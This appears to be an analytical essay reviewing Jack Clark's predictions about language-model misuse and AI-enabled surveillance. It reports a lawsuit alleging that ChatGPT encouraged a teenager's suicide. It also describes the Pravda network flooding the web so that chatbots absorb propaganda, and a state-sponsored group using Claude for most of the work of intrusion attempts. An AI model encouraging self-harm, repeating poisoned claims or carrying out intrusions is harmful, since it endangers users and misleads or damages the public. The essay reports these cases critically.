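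Limiting GPT-3 to access over the internet delayed copies for longer than the staged release of GPT-2 had. In May 2021, Clark (2021) reported in *Import AI 247* that a Chinese team had built PanGu, a model of about 200 billion parameters, though they had trained it on much less text than OpenAI used for GPT-3. The first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download, BLOOM, appeared in July 2022, more than two years after the GPT-3 paper, compared with a wait of six months for GPT-2.

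### Clark's verdict in 2024

In June 2024, Clark, by then at Anthropic, reviewed the GPT-2 predictions in issue 375 of the newsletter. He wrote that the things on the list had "absolutely" happened, but mostly much later and with much better models. Harms that he and his colleagues had thought imminent were further off and, so far, less significant than expected. They had also missed what he considered probably the most disruptive use of language models, which was people churning out low-grade material to make money online, without necessarily meaning harm.

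Clark was a fair judge of the malicious uses, but he did not discuss the absence of computer programming from the list of good ones. By July 2019, TabNine had released a code-completion tool based on GPT-2. In 2026, Clark reported that Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code.

One lesson Clark drew from the episode was that people who understand a technology can foresee what will happen without knowing when, on what scale or how badly. That becomes a serious problem when people use the forecast to justify policy now.

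Another explanation was that Clark and his colleagues had imagined the wrong kind of abuser. They had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Clark thought that abuse grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT arrived, but this is only part of the explanation. In 2019 a programmer named Adam King put GPT-2 on a website, TalkToTransformer, where anyone could type a sentence and the model would continue it. This easy interface to a mediocre model did not produce a wave of abuse, so the quality of the later models must have mattered too.

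He also thought OpenAI had made strong claims with too little evidence. For example, it had run no experiment on impersonation. It had tested fake news articles on readers, but that test came out six months after the prediction.

Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led more people to replicate it, because some wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students fit this account, since they set out to show that two people with no experience of language modelling could do it. The account does not fit Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built to study how to detect fake news, or Nvidia's version, which was five times the size of GPT-2 and good advertising for its chips. Hugging Face and the Grover team also followed OpenAI's cautious approach by adopting staged release. The evidence supports little more than a suspicion,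 which is how Clark described his idea.

His last lesson was that "you cannot control a technology" that gets so cheap so fast. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that the same job would cost $250 in 2024. He doubled both figures to be careful, which left the ratio unchanged. The cost had fallen by a factor of 200 in five years, or by nearly two-thirds every year.

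In *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison put the 2024 cost even lower, at around $20. That was roughly what Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just spent on reproducing the smallest GPT-2. Reproducing the full-size model a month later cost Karpathy $672, so Clark's estimate was somewhat low. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model comparable to GPT-2 for about $73. Clark was right about the trend but perhaps a year early.

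His conclusion goes further than the arithmetic supports. Falling costs mean that nobody can keep a particular level of ability scarce for long, but they do not rule out a delay at the frontier, where training costs have been rising. The two-year wait for an open equivalent of GPT-3 shows that such a delay can be substantial.

The review changed Clark's views on policy. He now preferred a few policies that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one future, and warned that governments seldom give back powers. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide. He still defended only one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. This was the safest item in the original post, because it is useful whether or not the predictions come true.

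### Misuse since the verdict

Clark wrote that the harms had been less significant "at least so far", and the evidence since then is mixed.

In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues reported a phishing experiment with 101 people. A language model researched some of them online and wrote each a personal email, and 54% clicked the link. Emails from human experts also got 54%, which suggests that an attacker no longer needs the expert. A generic phishing email got 12%, but it was not personalised, so that comparison is less useful. The following year, Heiding and Reuters sent chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked.

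Complaints to the FBI about phishing and similar tricks fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024, while reported losses rose from under $20 million to $70 million. The complaints don't show whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and many victims never complain. Still, these figures are more consistent with attacks becoming more effective than with attacks becoming vastly more common.

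Impersonation using AI was once hypothetical but has now happened. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. The researchers used invented characters, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users were furious, and the researchers did not publish the study.

Influence operations use language models routinely, with modest results. In June 2025 OpenAI described ten cases of misuse that it had shut down, several of them covert propaganda campaigns, and found that most of the campaigns had reached few real people. One Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write posts, replies to those posts, and a staff performance review. OpenAI can see only the misuse of its own models, and it has a reason to sound reassuring. Independent research is slightly more worrying. Morgan Wack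 and colleagues studied a Russian-linked news site that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles, and readers found them as persuasive as its earlier ones.

A newer tactic is to aim propaganda at language models. The pro-Russian Pravda network published millions of articles that few people read, apparently hoping that chatbots would absorb them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of 5% in their test. They argued that chatbots cite the network mostly on obscure questions that better sources have not covered.

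The effect that the 2019 list missed has grown the most. Graphite, a marketing company, used detection software on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and 2025. It found that AI-written articles overtook human ones in November 2024, five months after Clark's essay, and then levelled off at about half. The software wrongly flagged about 4% of human articles as AI-written, too few to change the overall result. Ahrefs, another marketing company, found some AI text on 74% of new web pages in April 2025, but only 2.5% were entirely machine-written. People read much less of this material than they could, since 86% of the articles Graphite found in Google's results were by humans.

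Two serious harms were missing from both the 2019 list and the 2024 review. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. In 2019 OpenAI had considered what people might do with machine-written text, but it did not mention models that take actions themselves or long private conversations with a model.

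Clark's verdict therefore holds up for most of the harms on the list, though phishing is the most likely exception. As a judgement about language models in general, "less significant than we thought" already looked dated by the end of 2025.

### Did he take his own advice?

In March 2025, nine months after warning that people in his position are bad at timing, Clark told Politico "we have this notion" that AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners would exist by late 2026 or early 2027. They would be able to use any computer interface, work alone on complex tasks for long periods, and operate drones or robots. Willison (2025) quoted the prediction in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*. He usually ignores such claims from companies that are raising money and lobbying, but made an exception because he respected Clark's newsletter.

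The "we" referred to Anthropic, which that same month gave the White House the same dates and used them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, among other policies. Clark's essay had warned against using a forecast this way. The prediction is not due until 2027, although models can already work alone on some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

Clark went further in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, which he published in *Import AI 458*, and made predictions for particular months. Two were for November 2026. He expected AI to be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" both to science and to the risk of biological weapons. This was correct, but it was a safe prediction. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry had been awarded partly for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In May 2025 Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because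 it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. Clark also expected AI to be managing "some chunks of my life" by November, which only he can check.

The later predictions are bolder. Clark predicts that by April 2027 people and an AI system will have made a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery, so it could be a long time before anyone can show that this prediction was wrong. He also predicts that autonomous companies will be earning tens of millions of dollars by November 2027, and that AI systems will be able to design their own successors without help by December 2028.

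Clark thus ignored his own advice on timing, but he followed it more closely on evidence. According to *Recursive self-improvement*, a summary of another essay he wrote in 2026, he based his forecast about self-designing AI on a collection of tests covering programming, reproducing research and managing other AI systems. He also changed his mind about slowing AI development. In 2024 he had objected to proposals for a worldwide halt, but at Oxford he said that if there were an elegant way to slow development, using it would probably be good.

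In the same essay, Clark also put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. His early predictions nearly always lacked a probability. On the Brier scale that Brundage used for his own forecasts, a forecast of exactly 60% would score 0.16 if it came true and 0.36 if it did not.

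## Predictions about surveillance

Clark made his first notable prediction about surveillance in November 2016, when he discussed Britain's new Investigatory Powers Act in issue 18 of Import AI. He said the law would force internet providers to record every website that each person in the country visited and keep the records for up to a year. The records would show when people visited each site, but not which pages they viewed. Clark expected machine learning to make the records far more revealing by letting spy agencies judge the national mood from changes in the popularity of particular sites, sort people into groups by their habits, and look for links between the groups.

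Clark overstated what the law did by itself. It lets the home secretary order a provider to keep such records, but ministers were slow to use the power. In March 2021 *Wired* reported that two providers were taking part in trials. An amendment in 2024 brought the law closer to what Clark had described. Before then, investigators generally had to start from a known person or a known visit to a site. The intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency can now ask which people used certain services during a given period, to find previously unknown suspects.

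That is a search for people by their habits, so Clark was partly right about the direction, though years early. Outsiders can't judge the scale because the government does not publish how much machine learning its agencies apply to these records. No public evidence shows the agencies using web traffic to gauge the national mood.

### Face recognition and city-wide tracking

Much of Import AI's surveillance coverage was news without predictions. In issue 89, in 2018, Clark reported that the Chinese face recognition company SenseTime had raised $600 million and hoped to process 100,000 live camera feeds at once. He also reported that another company was helping Shenzhen's government text jaywalkers pictures of their faces. His only forecast on China in that issue came from an essay on the history of Chinese technology policy. He thought China would probably try to reach the frontier of AI,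 turn the results into products, and use the income to pay for more research.

Chinese companies did sell face recognition around the world, but the last part of the prediction doesn't fit SenseTime well. The company reported a loss every year from 2018 to 2024, so investors paid for much of its research. By 2024, most of its revenue came from generative AI.

Clark made a milder forecast in issue 92. Chinese researchers had built a face recognition network with about a million parameters that ran in 24 milliseconds on a phone chip and scored 99.28% on a standard test. Clark correctly predicted that smaller networks would make it easier to put such systems in more places, though this was unlikely to be wrong.

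Clark made a riskier prediction in issue 140, around the start of April 2019. Nvidia and two universities had released CityFlow, a collection of video from 40 cameras at ten intersections in an American city, for training software to follow a car from one camera to the next. Clark accepted that the technology would make traffic safer and more efficient, but wrote that it "will also be plugged into" local police services and national and international intelligence systems. He complained that the researchers had not discussed this.

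The local and national parts came true. The American company Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and recognise cars by features such as colour, make and roof racks. Thousands of American police departments use them and can search one another's records. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had been running searches on behalf of federal immigration agents. Flock still relies mainly on licence plates, which police could read by machine long before CityFlow, so the research Clark described accounts for only part of the change.

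A few months later, Clark wrote in *Import AI 150* that deep learning was "irrevocably changing surveillance". He was summarising a survey of vehicle tracking in which all 12 deep learning methods beat all eight older ones. This was a sound judgement about the present. The same issue has an item criticising the FBI's use of face recognition, but it is by Matthew van der Merwe, who wrote the newsletter's policy section.

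### A scenario for 2025

Clark's most testable text on surveillance is *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020), published on 28 July 2020. He wrote it for Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), crowds are good at forecasting specific events in the near future but struggle with the big questions that interest policymakers. Foretell therefore started with a scenario, identified the trends that would lead towards it, and asked its roughly 1,000 members to forecast a measurable sign of each trend.

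Clark predicted that by 2025 the greatest threat to democracy would be cheap surveillance technology, developed and sold mainly by authoritarian countries. People in the United States would notice "relatively little overt surveillance", while people in China would live with the most advanced systems and with public campaigns praising them. Falling prices would put pressure on democracies to adopt the technology too.

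First, governments fighting COVID-19 want cameras that can, for example, tell whether people are keeping their distance. Businesses that have lost other customers rush to supply them, and researchers move to where the funding is. The systems then spread to other uses, such as watching crowds, following people and vehicles across a city, and mapping who knows whom.

In the second step, public opposition in democracies leads to laws that restrict surveillance, and scientists there turn to studying its harms, while China and other authoritarian states continue to expand its use. Wider use gives these states more data, which improves their systems and attracts companies and talent. They then export the technology, sometimes in exchange for data from the buyer, and their advantage keeps growing.

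Clark dated the scenario and made claims about causes that can be checked, but he gave it no probability, so it cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can. The first step would be a miss if the pandemic did not speed up surveillance technology, or if governments mostly shut down their pandemic systems. The second would be a miss if democracies did not restrict surveillance, or if authoritarian exporters gained no lead. The picture of 2025 would be a miss if most sellers were in democracies, or if Americans could plainly see themselves being watched.

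### How the metrics turned out

Clark proposed eight metrics to watch over the following year. Foretell's members forecast five of them.

| Metric | Outcome | Probability the crowd gave this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision's share of AI papers, July to December 2020 | Above 33%, up to 36% | 37% |
| New funding for face recognition companies, July to December 2020 | Under $200 million | 6% |
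| US government grants for surveillance-related AI research, June 2020 to May 2021 | Question cancelled | None |
| Share of US news articles about AI that mention privacy and security, mid-June to mid-August 2020 | Above 1%, up to 1.5% | 23% |
| Share of US news articles about face recognition with a negative tone, July to September 2020 | Above 40%, up to 50% | 28% |
| China's share of face recognition papers | Marked "Pending" | None |
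| Chinese exports of surveillance technology | Marked "Pending" | None |
| Use of face recognition in US cities | Marked "Pending" | None |

Facial recognition companies unexpectedly raised less than $500 million in new funding. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much new funding will facial recognition companies raise* (2020), the crowd had put a 75% chance on a total of at least that much. The count included only deals that reached the Crunchbase database within 30 days, but about 80% of deals usually did. The low total counts against the first step of the prediction, that companies would rush into surveillance in those months.

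The other results are weak evidence for or against Clark's scenario. His predictors were increases, but the questions were about levels, and nobody had set in advance which level would support the scenario. The measure of tone was also crude. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, software scored the mood of every article containing "facial recognition", so a report of a murder that police had solved with the technology could count as negative. The organisers cancelled the question on research grants because, in the Initiative's words, "back-filled data" had undermined it. The government had spent only $1.1 million on such grants in the first third of the year.

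A bigger weakness is that none of the five questions was about China, so the Chinese half of the scenario, which mattered most, has to be tested with other evidence. Clark asked readers to suggest ways of measuring Chinese use of face recognition, and the two metrics on Chinese research and exports were still pending on the archived page. CSET reports that Foretell became part of INFER, a larger government-backed programme, in January 2022.

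### The pandemic step

Some of what Clark feared happened. In January 2021 Singapore's government admitted that police could obtain data from TraceTogether, its contact-tracing system, after telling the public that the data was only for tracing infections. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou restricted the movement of more than 1,300 people by turning their health codes red, to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. The authorities later punished five officials.

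Peterson (2020) argued in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* that the pandemic had made Chinese surveillance more respectable by giving a public health purpose to tracking apps, drones and cameras outside people's homes. The pandemic also led Chinese companies to improve the technology itself, by upgrading face recognition to identify people in masks.

Most of the tracking systems built for the pandemic were later shut down. China switched off its national travel-tracking app in December 2022, and Britain closed its contact-tracing app the following spring. Many Western apps had worked by exchanging anonymous codes between nearby phones, which left little data for the police to reuse.

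Most of the systems that lasted were in use before the pandemic. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) found that at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance, 64 of them with face recognition. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries. According to Greitens (2020), Huawei claimed more than 700 cities as customers for its "safe city" systems, which combine cameras, police records and other data in one command centre. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the number of computer vision papers linked to surveillance patents had also grown fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

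The first step was therefore mostly wrong. Surveillance spread, and governments repurposed some pandemic data, but the pandemic seems to have been a minor cause.

### Exports and the data advantage

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on the second step in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They collected company announcements and news reports of international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, used software to identify the buyer and seller, and had a person check each deal. They found 1,636 deals. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

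On average, an autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones, while a strong democracy made 1.6 with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Strong democracies did not show this pattern, and neither did purchases of other advanced technologies such as robots. Purchases had also not been rising before the unrest. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. The purchases coincided with a decline in political institutions, though that does not prove that the cameras caused it.

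This supports Clark's idea that surveillance technology would flow from China to governments likely to misuse it, but not his claim that authoritarian countries would be the main sellers. China's 250 deals are about 15% of the total, and most of the other leading exporters are democracies. Peterson and Hoffman (2022) list the United States, Israel, Japan, South Korea and several European countries among the active exporters, and note that American companies supply much of the underlying hardware. China did export to more countries than the United States, 83 compared with 48, according to Biometric Update's *How China outsells everyone on facial recognition surveillance*. But the deal counts don't reflect the size of each deal, and these figures stop in 2021, too early to show whether China's lead grew as Clark expected.

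His reasoning about data was good. Brookings' *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* reports that Chinese face recognition benefited from both large government datasets and government demand. Exchanges of technology for data had also begun by the time he wrote. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk made an agreement with Zimbabwe that was expected to give the company images of Zimbabwean faces, which its software recognised poorly.

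He was also right that bias would be less of a problem for these countries. *Should cities ban facial recognition technology?* (Tuxford, 2020) recounts a study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that some algorithms misidentified African-American and Asian faces up to 100 times more often than white ones. In the same study, many algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. But these countries do not produce all the best algorithms. NEC of Japan and Idemia of France have continued to score at or near the top of NIST's tests.

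### Laws in democracies

Clark's expectation of restrictive laws came closest to being right in Europe. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. It restricts police much less when they run face recognition on recorded video. In 2025 Hungary extended face recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march, and legal experts said this probably broke the Act.

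Police in England and Wales, by contrast, used live facial recognition cameras on marked vans to scan about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and its restrictions came from cities. San Francisco, Oakland, Somerville and Cambridge had all banned government use of face recognition by February 2020, before Clark wrote his scenario. EFF, a digital rights group, counted four more cities that passed bans that year, and at least 13 municipalities had bans by January 2021. *A Truth Serum for Your Personal Perspective on Facial Recognition Software* (Rudin and Bushway, 2021) notes that IBM and Amazon had also paused their face recognition work. Clark's scenario extended a trend that was strongest in the summer he wrote it.

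The trend then weakened. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022. San Francisco kept its ban, but in March 2024 its voters approved a measure giving police more freedom to use cameras and drones and to test new surveillance tools. "Consistent pushback from the public" was always doubtful. ITIF's *New Polls Show Facial Recognition Supported By Majority of Americans* (2021) cites a survey in which 83% wanted governments to improve police use of face recognition rather than ban it. ITIF opposes bans, and the survey came from NetChoice, a technology trade group, but the San Francisco vote also suggests that the public did not consistently oppose surveillance.

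### "Relatively little overt surveillance"

"Relatively", one of the two qualifiers in this phrase, implies a comparison with China, and the contrast is still enormous. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, describes a police platform in Xinjiang that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources. The platform can flag people as suspicious for praying, travelling or using their phones in certain ways, often without a human decision. Nothing known in the United States is comparable. China has responded to some objections. Rules in force from June 2025 stop businesses from making face recognition the only way to prove identity when other methods would work, but they do little to restrain the police.

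The claim covers only overt surveillance, so some of the worst American cases don't count against it. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that, despite the city's restrictions, New Orleans police had for two years received live face recognition alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, a practice few residents could have noticed.

Governments also used face recognition openly. In 2025 immigration agents began photographing people in the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with some 200 million images in government databases, and people could not refuse. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. Face scans also became routine at airport security, though citizens may decline them. Since December 2025, border officers have been allowed to photograph all foreigners entering or leaving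 the United States.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The government showed far less restraint than Clark had expected of democracies, though its refusal does not show that mass surveillance was taking place. Clark's company is also a party to the case.

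Clark's phrase was a fair description for an ordinary American in early 2025, but by the end of that year it was wrong for many immigrants and for people living where immigration agents were active. Immigration enforcement drove the change, and the causes Clark gave, the pandemic and competition with China, had little to do with it. His 2024 remarks about bad timing do not cover this kind of error, which concerns who would use the technology and why.

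### What video tracking could do by 2025

Five years after the scenario, Clark returned to the subject in *Import AI 419*, where he discussed CrowdTrack, a test from Fudan University in Shanghai for software that tracks pedestrians. It contains 33 videos and more than 5,000 individual paths. Some of the footage comes from building sites, where helmets and identical work clothes make faces less useful, so the software has to rely on body shape and the way people walk.

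Clark wrote that AI could by then do most kinds of video surveillance but still had trouble following many people through a fast-moving crowd. He also repeated the scenario's strongest idea, that AI lowers the cost of repression because a police state can pay fewer people to watch. In 2020 he had listed monitoring the behaviour of large crowds first among the uses for repurposed pandemic systems, but in 2025 tracking the individuals in a fast-moving crowd was still a research problem.
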